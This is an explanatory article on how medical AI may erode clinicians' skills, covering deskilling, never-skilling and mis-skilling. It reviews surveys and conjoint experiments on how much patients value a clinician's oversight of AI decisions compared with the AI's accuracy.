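# Clinical deskilling and medical AI: which skill losses concern the public, and why they matter for human oversight

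## Skill, AI assistance and oversight in medicine

Clinical deskilling is the loss of medical skill that may follow when artificial intelligence takes over work that doctors and nurses used to do themselves. A radiologist may now start from marks that software has placed on a scan instead of searching it unaided, and a family doctor can ask a chatbot which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms. Both may do better work with this help. The worry is that they could become less able to work without it or to notice its errors, which hospitals and patients count on them to catch.

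The idea of deskilling comes from the study of industrial work. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist writer, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers broke skilled trades into simple, standardised tasks, so that planning moved to the office and the workers' jobs took little expertise. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, apply the idea to hospitals, where physicians may shift from diagnosing and treating patients to validating an AI system's recommendations. Braverman was describing jobs, which can come to demand less skill while the people in them remain skilled. The word usually has a slightly different meaning in medicine, where it refers to clinicians, individually or as a profession, losing a skill they once had, mostly through lack of practice. Used broadly, it also covers trainees who never acquire the skill because AI did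 the work that would have taught it.

### How clinicians acquire and keep skill

Much of clinical skill is practical and cannot be learned from reading alone. The Royal Colleges of Physicians in the UK use an examination called PACES to test trainee doctors on taking a patient's history, examining the body, communicating and making decisions. Natali and colleagues describe medical training as a process in which novices work through progressively harder cases under supervision and gain autonomy as they go.

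Mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast, shows the process unusually clearly because American regulators specify how much supervised practice physicians need. Before a physician may interpret mammograms independently, the Food and Drug Administration generally requires at least 240 supervised readings within the preceding six months. For cases where two physicians read together, the 1999 edition of the regulations, GPO's *Title 21 CFR I*, defines supervision as reviewing the trainee's diagnosis, discussing it, confirming it and signing the report before it enters the patient's records. The trainee makes a diagnosis and soon learns whether a more experienced physician agrees, which provides a lot of correction over 240 examinations.

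To stay qualified, physicians must interpret 960 mammograms every 24 months, an average of 40 a month, and earn 15 credits of continuing education every three years, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). The current federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require physicians who fall short of 960 to return to reading under direct supervision until they have read 240 examinations or brought their two-year total up to 960, whichever takes fewer examinations.

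A rule like this implies that skill fades without practice, a principle Natali and colleagues cite as "use it or lose it". But a count of examinations is only a rough measure of practice, because a radiologist who searched every image and one who looked mainly where software pointed could both reach 960. Tacit knowledge, rules of thumb and skill with people are difficult to measure even roughly, and according to the review, they can decline too gradually for anyone to notice.

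### Where AI enters care

How much practice clinicians give up depends on which tasks AI does for them. AI scribes do mostly clerical work. They listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. This may not harm clinicians' skills, although deciding what belongs in a note takes some clinical thought.

Other tools answer clinical questions. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that many American clinicians use to search the medical literature, is the largest example in the recent research. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, told The New York Times that the app had begun as a place to look up facts and had become "a consultant, a thought partner". Long finds that the exchange forces deeper thinking, the opposite of what people worried about deskilling would expect.

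AI can take over part of the work of examining medical images. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, software can analyse the video in real time and flag adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to do about each flag. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes Polish specialists who used such a system on some days but not others. Without it, they found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced.

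Software can also work as a second reader. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and an AI system can replace one of them. The order of work matters because a radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the software's still does a full search, and the software's reading serves as a check on it. If the radiologist sees the software's marks first, the arrangement is much closer to the colonoscopy case.

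Triage means deciding which patients need care most urgently. A general chatbot can attempt this from a written description of symptoms, with mixed results so far. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence erred on the side of caution. Both tests used prepared cases, so they are limited evidence of how triage software performs in a working emergency department. They do show that a clinician would need to catch patients the software has ranked too low, who may then go unseen for hours.

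Finally, some systems diagnose disease from images without a clinician interpreting them. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised one of these, IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. A primary care office can use it without an eye specialist.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, whose definitions the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, divides AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software detects relevant data and leaves all interpretation to the physician, according to the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*. Augmentative software also analyses or quantifies the data. Robeznieks, in *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices*, gives the example of a program that helps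 assess the severity of a patient's coronary artery disease. Autonomous software draws the conclusion itself.

### How many clinicians use AI

The share of American doctors using AI at work multiple times a day rose from 10% to 38% in a single year, and the share of nurses rose from 16% to 32%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States for the report between 11 and 14 March 2026. The figure for doctors has been widely repeated, and ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) describes it as daily use. Daily use is actually higher, and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports it as 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses. The share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43% to 9% over the same year.

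These results call for some caution because Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software and Ipsos recruited the respondents through online panels. Even a perfectly random sample of 203 doctors would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on the 38%. The 28-point rise is too large for sampling error to explain, but the 38% figure itself is imprecise.

Larger surveys agree that more physicians are using AI but differ on how many. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure for AI use is 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who named at least one use in their own practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, reported lower figures in March 2026: 54% of 3,151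 physicians used AI in their practice, and 37% used it at least daily. Some of those answers dated from the spring of 2025, which is old for such a fast-changing field. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians in a new Doximity survey used AI every day.

For deskilling, what clinicians use AI for matters more than how often they open it. The AMA survey gives the shares of physicians who had brought each use into their practice:

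| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Reading and writing are the most common uses, and help with diagnosis is the least common of the seven. But the wording of the question can change such figures considerably. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 41% of doctors said they used AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", which combines a demanding judgement with a routine lookup.

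All of these are doctors' own accounts of what they do. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 instead tracked use of the OpenEvidence platform by 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of people using the platform each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time they sent it 270 million queries. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Choosing a treatment also takes clinical judgement, and clinicians often ask about it, so AI plays a part in that judgement even though diagnosis ranks low in the AMA's list. Clinicians also often ask about areas outside their own specialty, where they may have had little skill to lose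 and may be poorly placed to spot a bad answer for reasons unrelated to deskilling.

### Human oversight and the human in the loop

Human oversight is a person's ability and authority to check, correct or stop an AI system's decisions, and it requires both. A nurse may be able to tell that an alert is mistaken but have no permission to override it. If a doctor has the authority to sign off a reading but could not have made or judged it, signing off provides no protection.

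"Human in the loop" is a narrower term than "oversight" and means that a clinician reviews each AI output before it takes effect. A hospital can also oversee a system by auditing a sample of its past decisions or switching it off when errors mount, but with these methods alone, no clinician checks each output for errors before it affects a patient.

An earlier version of the billing taxonomy, AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, splits autonomous AI into three levels, and the clinician's role changes at each. At Level I, the system offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a human is fully in the loop because nothing happens until a physician acts on it. At Level II, the system sets the plan in motion but alerts the physician, who has an opportunity to override it. At Level III, the system begins managing the patient, and a physician who disagrees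 must take the initiative to contest it. Oversight at higher levels therefore depends more on clinicians noticing problems without being asked to look for them.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 89% of patients thought it important for human experts to validate the sources behind AI-generated content. Similarly, patients accept a role for AI in decisions about their care as long as human oversight remains, according to Thompson (2026) in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

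People want clinicians to check medical AI, but using it may weaken their ability to do so. If software reading a mammogram misses a tumour, the radiologist will catch the miss only by searching the unmarked part of the image. On most other days, the software has made that search feel unnecessary. Better software also misses fewer tumours, so radiologists get less practice at catching its errors.

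It is not yet certain that AI erodes clinical skill. Natali and colleagues stress that it does not do so everywhere, and that a well-designed system can teach by adapting cases to the learner. Optimists in their review compare AI to the stethoscope, which extended what physicians could do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because many AI tools take over the interpretation that a stethoscope leaves to the physician. The pessimists had little hard evidence either. Of the 22 medical papers on deskilling in the systematic part of the review, six were interview studies of people's attitudes and the rest were reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

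## Kinds of clinical skill loss

Writers on medical AI use "deskilling" to describe a surgeon whose hands are out of practice, a resident who never learned to plan an operation and a profession that has forgotten a technique. These losses differ in how easy they are to notice and in what would repair them. For any case, it helps to ask separately who loses the skill, how the loss happens and which skill it is.

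### Who loses the skill

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, identify three kinds of deskilling. Individual doctors may gradually lose a skill through lack of practice because a machine now does the task. New doctors may never learn the skill because the machine has made it seem redundant. The profession as a whole may lose the skill once nobody remembers how to do the task without the machine.

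These losses differ mainly in who is left to help. A cardiologist who has forgotten something can ask a colleague. If a whole generation of trainees has not learned a skill, older doctors can still practice and teach it until they retire. After that, someone would have to reconstruct it from textbooks and recordings, and much of what skilled clinicians know has never been written down.

In pathology, the study of tissue samples, one loss of skill could lead to another. If AI handles all the simple cases, pathologists may lose familiarity with common lesions, and future generations might no longer diagnose most of them with ease, according to a paper by Nakagawa and colleagues that Natali and colleagues cite. Senior doctors who have relied on AI for years may also be less able to teach complex decisions and hands-on techniques.

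Sparrow and Hatherley expect the first generation of doctors who work with AI to lose less skill than later generations. They also think the loss may matter less over time, because AI will presumably become more reliable. But their argument about fragility suggests that even a reliable system could be dangerous if most hospitals used it. Hospitals have a duty to use the best system available, and the system with the most users collects the most data for improving it, so a single product could end up reading nearly every chest X-ray. It might rarely fail, but one failure could affect hundreds of thousands of patients when few doctors could still spot it.

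A profession can keep a skill even when some of its members lose it. A health system needs only some doctors who can perform a rare procedure, as long as patients can reach them in time.

### How the loss happens

Medical educators have begun to separate three processes: deskilling in the narrow sense, never-skilling and mis-skilling (e.g. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*). Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, explains all three through illness scripts, which are doctors' mental pictures of how each disease tends to appear. In deskilling, a doctor's existing script may fade because the doctor leaves the work of recalling and comparing diseases to software. In never-skilling, a trainee who always gets the diagnosis from software may never form the script. In mis-skilling, faulty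 output can leave a doctor with an inaccurate script.

Narrow deskilling builds up from decisions that may each be reasonable. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, consider it the most visible of the three processes, because a doctor who once did well in an assessment now does worse. They also consider it the easiest to reverse, in principle, by restoring the practice that AI replaced. The American rules on returning to supervised mammogram reading rest on a similar assumption.

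Both claims need qualification. A decline is visible only if someone measured the doctor's earlier performance and then tests the doctor without AI. Good results with AI can conceal poor results without it, as Greengrass points out, so a hospital's ordinary records may not reveal the decline. Restoring practice means doctors must work without a tool that may be helping their patients. Panesar and colleagues, in a neurosurgery paper that Natali and colleagues review, suspect that surgeons would find it hard to keep emphasizing manual skill when they owe patients the best treatment available.

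Never-skilling, which Natali and colleagues call "upskilling inhibition", requires teaching because the clinician has no earlier skill to revive. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a resident planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Normally the resident interprets the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If AI immediately supplies the classification, the relevant anatomy and a way to fix the bone, the resident may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce one. An experienced surgeon can treat the same output as a second opinion because they have years of cases to compare it with.

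Cottingham (2026) summarises a proposal by Ke, Liu and colleagues that never-skilling comes about in three ways. AI may supply the answers, so students never have to reason them out. Students may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking and no longer recognise when they are unsure. Tsim and colleagues agree that students who get their answers from AI may not learn to reason, but regard misplaced trust and poor self-monitoring as consequences of this rather than separate causes.

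Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because nobody's performance falls. An educator would have to compare trainees with an earlier group who learned without AI, or test them unaided against a fixed standard. Trainees' everyday work may reveal little about their skill. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends tracking trainees' skills over the long term, and perhaps restricting their access to AI until they have basic competence. Teachers can teach the missing skills later if they have those skills themselves.

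Grover predicts in *Neverskilling* that this "certainly will happen" to people who enter medicine having only known a world with AI. Tsim and colleagues report no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees so far, and they offer their own account as hypotheses to test.

Mis-skilling may be the hardest of the three to reverse. A doctor who has learned a wrong rule must suppress it before learning the right one, and Tsim and colleagues cite research in cognitive science on why unlearning is harder than learning from scratch. The doctor is also unlikely to notice the error, because learning a wrong rule feels the same as learning a right one. A supervisor could find it by comparing the doctor's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but not with the answers of the software the doctor learned it from. Experienced doctors are at risk too, particularly when they consult AI about specialties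 they do not know well.

Tsim and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues as direct evidence of mis-skilling. Medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than without explanations, and their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. These errors count as mis-skilling only if they last. A student who follows a bad explanation on one case and reasons correctly on the next has relied on AI too much but has not learned anything incorrect.

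### Which skills clinicians lose

Natali and colleagues identified 17 concerns about deskilling in the 22 papers they systematically reviewed. They sorted 12 of the concerns under the clinical skills tested in the PACES examination and created two more groups for the other five. The counts below come from the review's summary table and indicate what people worry about, not how often a loss occurs.

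| Group | Concerns, with the number of papers raising each |
|---|---|
| Physical examination and signs | Weaker examination skills (6); weaker manual skills (5); less skill development (3) |
| Communication and patients' concerns | Worse communication (4); worse relationship with patients (5) |
| Differential diagnosis | Lower accuracy (4); weaker knowledge and interpretation (8) |
| Clinical judgement | Poorer reasoning (8); reluctance to give a definite assessment (4); poorer decisions (5) |
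| Patient welfare | Weaker moral skills (4); less patient safety (2) |
| Organisational | Harm to the system's integrity (4); harm to teamwork and shared awareness (2) |
| Specific to AI | Errors from human–computer interaction (2); dependence and less motivation to learn (5); inability to understand or challenge outputs (6) |

Some entries in the table are not skills. Skilled work protects patient safety, and dependence on AI may cause skill loss. "Less skill development" is never-skilling, the failure to gain a skill, and could affect any of the groups. Natali and colleagues criticise the literature for conflating never-skilling with the erosion of skill. They also acknowledge that PACES tests trainees under controlled conditions and may not capture the complexity of real practice.

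The review also divides deskilling into technical, decision-making, social, moral and semiotic types. Together, the two schemes cover five broad kinds of skill, with considerable overlap.

Perceptual and manual skills include hearing a heart murmur, feeling an enlarged liver and steering an endoscope. In anaesthesia, Ruskin and colleagues predict that manual skill will atrophy as practitioners come to rely on automation. Research on pilots gives some reason to doubt this. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues found that automation left manual skill largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Natali and colleagues, however, cite evidence that manual flying declines as well, and American regulators have urged airlines to make sure pilots practise it.

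It can be hard to tell which skill has declined. The Polish specialists who found fewer adenomas without AI needed to steer the camera well and to recognise a growth when it came into view. A decline in either skill could have lowered their detection rate.

Diagnostic reasoning covers two of the review's groups. Differential diagnosis means working out which of several diseases best explains a patient's symptoms, and clinical judgement means deciding how to investigate and treat the problem. Weaker reasoning would damage both. Levy and colleagues worry that trainee eye doctors may diagnose and treat from detailed eye scans without thoroughly examining the patient, which would also affect their examination skills. The reluctance to give a definite assessment is slightly different, because a doctor who still reasons well may have lost confidence.

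Semiotic deskilling is a weakening of the ability to interpret situations. The concern is that physicians become more attentive to electronic records and decision software and less sensitive to the signs patients give, including how they look, what they say and what they leave out. The loss would therefore involve perceptual, diagnostic and social skills.

Communication includes taking a history, explaining a diagnosis and responding to a family's worries. Lu argues that physicians may become so preoccupied with an AI tool's results that they neglect the patient. Diagnosis would then suffer too, because doctors learn to recognise patterns of symptoms partly through face-to-face conversation.

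Moral deskilling, a term that Natali and colleagues take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is the loss of the capacity for ethical judgement and care through lack of practice. A doctor may become less able to notice that a recommended treatment conflicts with what a patient values. Moral deskilling overlaps with the loss of communication skills, because a doctor who rarely practises explaining risks and alternatives may obtain a signed consent form from a patient who has not understood the choice.

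Many clinicians have never had the skill of supervising a machine, so it is an odd item in a list of losses. It involves knowing where a system tends to go wrong and being prepared to overrule it. In an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, Ganjoo expects this skill to matter more in future than knowing the most facts. Clinicians who gained it would be re-skilling, exchanging some older skills for new ones. But the new skill probably cannot replace the older ones entirely. Interviewees in a study by Hallowell and colleagues feared that clinicians who relied less on their own judgement would be less able to validate an algorithm's output or recognise its biases.

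### Deskilling and its look-alikes

Deskilling is a loss of the ability to work without AI, whereas over-reliance and automation bias concern how a clinician uses it. Testing the clinician without AI can distinguish them. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading from software but interprets similar images correctly without it has shown automation bias. If the radiologist also struggles without the software, they may have lost the skill or may never have had it.

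Papers often conflate these ideas. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, discusses automation bias and over-reliance under the heading of deskilling. Kapoor and colleagues, whom Natali and colleagues cite, illustrate deskilling with a study in which residents were less accurate at reading heart tracings that a computer had mislabelled, but the residents could have made these errors without losing any skill.

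Natali and colleagues found that authors also disagree on whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. Both could be true, since doctors who rely on AI get less practice, and losing skill gives them more reason to rely on it. However, a deskilled doctor who depends heavily on AI is not necessarily over-reliant, because doing so may be the right decision if the software is very accurate.

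Job loss is easier to separate from skill loss. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. None of them raised a concern that AI would make their role redundant, but some feared that it would make doctors lose their skill.

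*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* defines deskilling to include a decline in professional autonomy, the freedom to make one's own decisions at work. But a doctor who must follow a fixed protocol may still know what to do without it. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan describe something similar among local experts in poorer settings whom AI developers employ to collect data through standardised tasks. The work uses little of what these experts know, which is deskilling in Braverman's industrial sense and may lead to actual loss of skill if it goes on long enough.

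Doctors have always lost skills as new techniques replaced old ones. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, calls a skill obsolete when the task it served has disappeared or something has definitively replaced it. Losing such a skill may do no harm. To decide whether a skill is still necessary, Sparrow and Hatherley would ask how likely the technology is to fail and for how long, how important and urgent the procedure is, and what alternatives doctors would have. The answers can differ between a city hospital and a remote clinic, and can change as the technology improves.

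Germenis is mainly concerned with doctors who keep their skills while medicine redefines the disease. For example, after treatment for a blood cancer, conventional tests may indicate remission while a sensitive molecular test still detects traces of the cancer. A doctor who understands remission and relapse may struggle to explain what this patient has. Germenis calls this deskilling because the old competence is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The doctor has not lost a skill in the usual medical sense, and more practice without AI would not solve the problem.

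### Four hard cases

A doctor who can no longer count blood cells by hand has lost a skill, but the loss hardly matters in most hospitals. Automated analysers do the counting, and a laboratory whose analyser breaks down can usually use another. The skill is obsolete for the doctor, but the profession cannot give it up completely because laboratory staff still examine blood under a microscope when an analyser flags something abnormal.

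Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread are an example of never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite Ke and colleagues as saying that these surgeons never learned to operate without it and do not need to. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to an open operation partway through, for example because of heavy bleeding, and one who cannot depends on having a colleague nearby who can. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because keyhole surgeons still perform the operation themselves and gain experience with every patient, whereas a doctor who leaves a scan to software may get no practice.

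A junior doctor who has always seen the ECG machine's reading first is harder to classify. They may never have learned to interpret a tracing unaided, or they may have absorbed the machine's typical mistakes. If they read tracings well with the printout covered but defer to it when it is visible, the problem is automation bias. There may also be no problem. Several clinicians who spoke to Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues had learned early on to ignore or distrust the machine's interpretation.

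One junior doctor in those interviews remembered a printout that reported a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, which the doctor could not find on the tracing. "I was terrified," the doctor said. The doctor had evidently formed an independent reading, but the machine's result made that reading hard to trust. A consultant in the same study was more relaxed about the future and said that "we always lose skills as technology develops". But the consultant also called current automated readings "wildly inaccurate", which is a good reason not to regard ECG reading as obsolete yet.

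Finally, a doctor may keep a skill but stop using it. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition of deskilling that would include this doctor, because it refers to "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". The doctor has not lost the skill in the narrow sense, but the patient may be no better off, since an endoscopist who could find a growth but has stopped searching carefully will still miss it.

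The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. A doctor who has changed habits may need only a different routine. For breast screening, Carter and colleagues (cited by Natali and colleagues) suggest revealing the AI's output only after the human readers have decided. A doctor who has lost the ability needs retraining. An examination may not show how a doctor behaves at work, because someone who knows it is a test will search carefully, then return to the clinic and wait for the software's flags. If this goes on long enough, the doctor may also lose the ability through lack of practice.

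## How much people value human oversight of medical decisions

Most people say they want a person to check what medical AI does, as patients did in the Wolters Kluwer survey. Respondents give up nothing by saying so, but checking AI takes up a lot of clinicians' time. Finding out what people would give up to have a clinician involved is more informative, and researchers often use conjoint experiments to do this.

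### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Researchers decide which features to include and what values each can take. For example, respondents might choose between imaginary medical visits, with software randomly setting whether each visit includes a doctor and how accurate the AI is.

A single choice reveals little because the visits usually differ in several ways. Over thousands of choices, however, visits with and without a doctor are alike on average in every other feature. If people choose 60% of the visits with a doctor and 40% of those without one, the doctor accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes and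 the others vary at random.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) compares two values of a feature, so its size depends on which two the researchers choose. Accuracy will seem much more important when accurate AI is compared with dangerous AI than when it is compared with AI that is almost as good. These differences in comparison explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether people prefer human oversight or better AI.

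### An American experiment

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2024 with 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent compared six pairs of visits (36,000 visits in total). They chose one visit from each pair, briefly explained their choice and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

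The visits varied in six ways: whether a clinician was present, how the AI's performance compared with that of doctors, what was known about its training data, and whether it had the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital. The Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical centre, stood in for the national testing laboratories that some experts have proposed. These were the effects on people's choices:

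| Feature of the visit | Compared with | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI equal to a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI equal to a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 0.119 |
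| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 0.078 |

All these effects were statistically significant. A clinician's presence mattered more than any one form of official approval. People were no less likely to choose AI trained disproportionately on data from wealthy white men than AI whose training data they knew nothing about.

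Bracic and colleagues describe the clinician's AMCE of 0.184 as making people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, but the figure is in percentage points. Respondents chose one visit from each pair, and about half of the visits included a clinician, so they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. These percentages include many pairs in which both visits had a clinician or neither did. When only one visit had a clinician, people chose it about 68% of the time, assuming that each visit had an even and independent chance of including one. This is a clear preference, but in almost a third of these pairs people chose the visit without a clinician, presumably often because it had better AI.

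The paper concludes that the AI's performance mattered most, which is true over the whole range on offer. Going from the worst AI to the best adds 0.325, compared with 0.184 for including a clinician. But few hospitals would knowingly use AI that was worse than a general practitioner. If the AI is already as good as one, making it better than a specialist adds only 0.134 (0.325 − 0.191), which is less than including a clinician adds. Making the same improvement from specialist level adds 0.077. On average, then, people would give up a clinician to avoid bad AI, but not to turn reasonably good AI into excellent AI. As AI improves, the choice between a clinician and excellent AI becomes the more realistic one.

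These figures do not show how the features combine. The clinician's 0.184 is an average over visits with every level of AI, including the worst. Respondents may have wanted a clinician mainly as protection against bad AI, in which case 0.184 would overstate how much they wanted one alongside excellent AI. If a hospital had to choose between generalist-level AI with a clinician and above-specialist AI without one, adding up the effects would give the first option 0.375 and the second 0.325. But the addition assumes that a clinician is worth the same whatever the quality of the AI, which the paper does not test.

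When respondents in the experiment explained their first choice, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician. Their trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as their choices, except that generalist-level AI raised trust more than a clinician did. Women trusted visits involving AI less than men did, but the features of a visit influenced both groups' choices in much the same way.

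Bracic and colleagues also point out that AI could bring care to places with too few clinicians, but that patients there may be reluctant to use it without a clinician.

### Surveys that put responsibility first

Two earlier surveys seem to contradict the American result. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the survey for Singapore, where 596 people completed it in 2023. In both countries, respondents chose between three AI systems that a hospital might use for their diagnosis or treatment. The researchers calculated how much each feature of the systems influenced people's choices, expressed as weights that add up to 100%.

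| Feature of the AI system | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How explainable its output is | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether it has passed through a test for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How well it performs compared with a doctor | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Whether doctors use it for severe illnesses | 1.5% | about 11% |
| Whether it suggests diagnoses or treatments | 3.0% | about 5% |

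Performance mattered little in these surveys partly because neither offered AI that was worse than a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed no health service would introduce such a system, but acknowledge that including one would probably have changed the result. The American figures fit this explanation, because a clinician also mattered more than performance once the AI was at least as good as a general practitioner.

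The range is probably not the whole explanation, because responsibility had seven times the weight of performance in Denmark, a much larger gap than in the American experiment. The surveys also described human involvement differently. Bracic and colleagues told people only that a clinician was present. Danish respondents had to choose whether a doctor or the AI system would be responsible for the decision. An AI system cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence, so some respondents may have thought that making it responsible meant nobody would be. It would be reasonable to give up a lot of accuracy to avoid that.

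Differences between the two populations may also matter. About half of the Singaporean respondents believed, to some extent or strongly, that AI would cause unintentional harm to people, compared with about a quarter of the Danes. Yet the Singaporeans put less weight on the doctor's responsibility, so greater fear of AI does not necessarily come with stronger demand for a doctor to take charge.

### Surveys that put performance first

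*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a vignette experiment with 3,030 people in Germany. Each person read two descriptions of a hospital that used AI, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, and rated their support for each on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly varied the AI's reliability, transparency, autonomy and cost.

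Reliability influenced support for the AI the most. For diagnosis, compared with an AI that made as many mistakes as doctors, support was 0.70 points higher for one that made fewer and 0.78 points lower for one that made more. Support was 0.41 points lower when the AI decided on its own than when it worked with doctors who made the decisions. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's answers, while autonomy explained no more than 1.3%.

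This result may understate how much Germans care about oversight, because the experiment also included some oversight under "transparency". In the most transparent version, doctors could trace how the AI worked and the hospital monitored it constantly. In the least transparent version, neither was true, and support for AI diagnosis fell by 0.86 points, more than for any other change from the comparison version. Because the two features always changed together, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the lack of monitoring.

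In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies that used discrete choice experiments, including the Danish and Singaporean surveys. The studies covered 30 uses of medical AI, and effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of them, four of which came from a single Australian study. However, the review's table shows that only five of the 27 studies included responsibility as a feature. Responsibility came first in the Danish and Singaporean surveys, and effectiveness came first in the other three. Most of the studies therefore could not have found that people care more about responsibility than effectiveness.

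Zhang and colleagues also warn that the range of values used in a study can distort its results. In one Chinese study, the AI's accuracy varied from 60% to 100%, while the time to reach a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes. Time may have seemed unimportant because no one faced a long wait.

Some studies in the review measured how much people value human involvement, in money or time. Members of the Australian public were willing to pay US$79 for AI that assisted with radiotherapy instead of acting autonomously, more than for any other feature in that study. Radiation oncology professionals in a separate Australian experiment cared more about accuracy. They valued keeping it at its current level at 111 minutes of time, compared with 32 minutes for keeping the AI in an assistive role. Professionals may have more confidence in the technology, or they may know how much work checking it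 involves.

### What the clinician does with the AI

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (2026) describes a Chinese experiment that tested how people react when a doctor is present but leaves the decision to an AI. Its 2,790 participants imagined seeing a family doctor, Dr Zhang, about a persistent headache. Dr Zhang always had 15 years of clinical experience, but the AI's role varied. In one version, the AI only organised the patient's records. In another, it suggested a diagnosis that the doctor insisted on checking, and in a third, the doctor followed its plan completely. A comparison group read about a doctor who used no AI.

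Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to continue seeing this doctor. The average was 5.94 without AI. With a general-purpose AI model, it was 5.24 when the AI organised records, 5.19 when the doctor checked the AI's diagnosis and 4.16 when the doctor deferred to the AI's diagnosis. People evidently disliked even administrative AI, but minded much more when an experienced doctor stopped exercising independent judgement. Ratings were somewhat higher when the model was described as specifically medical.

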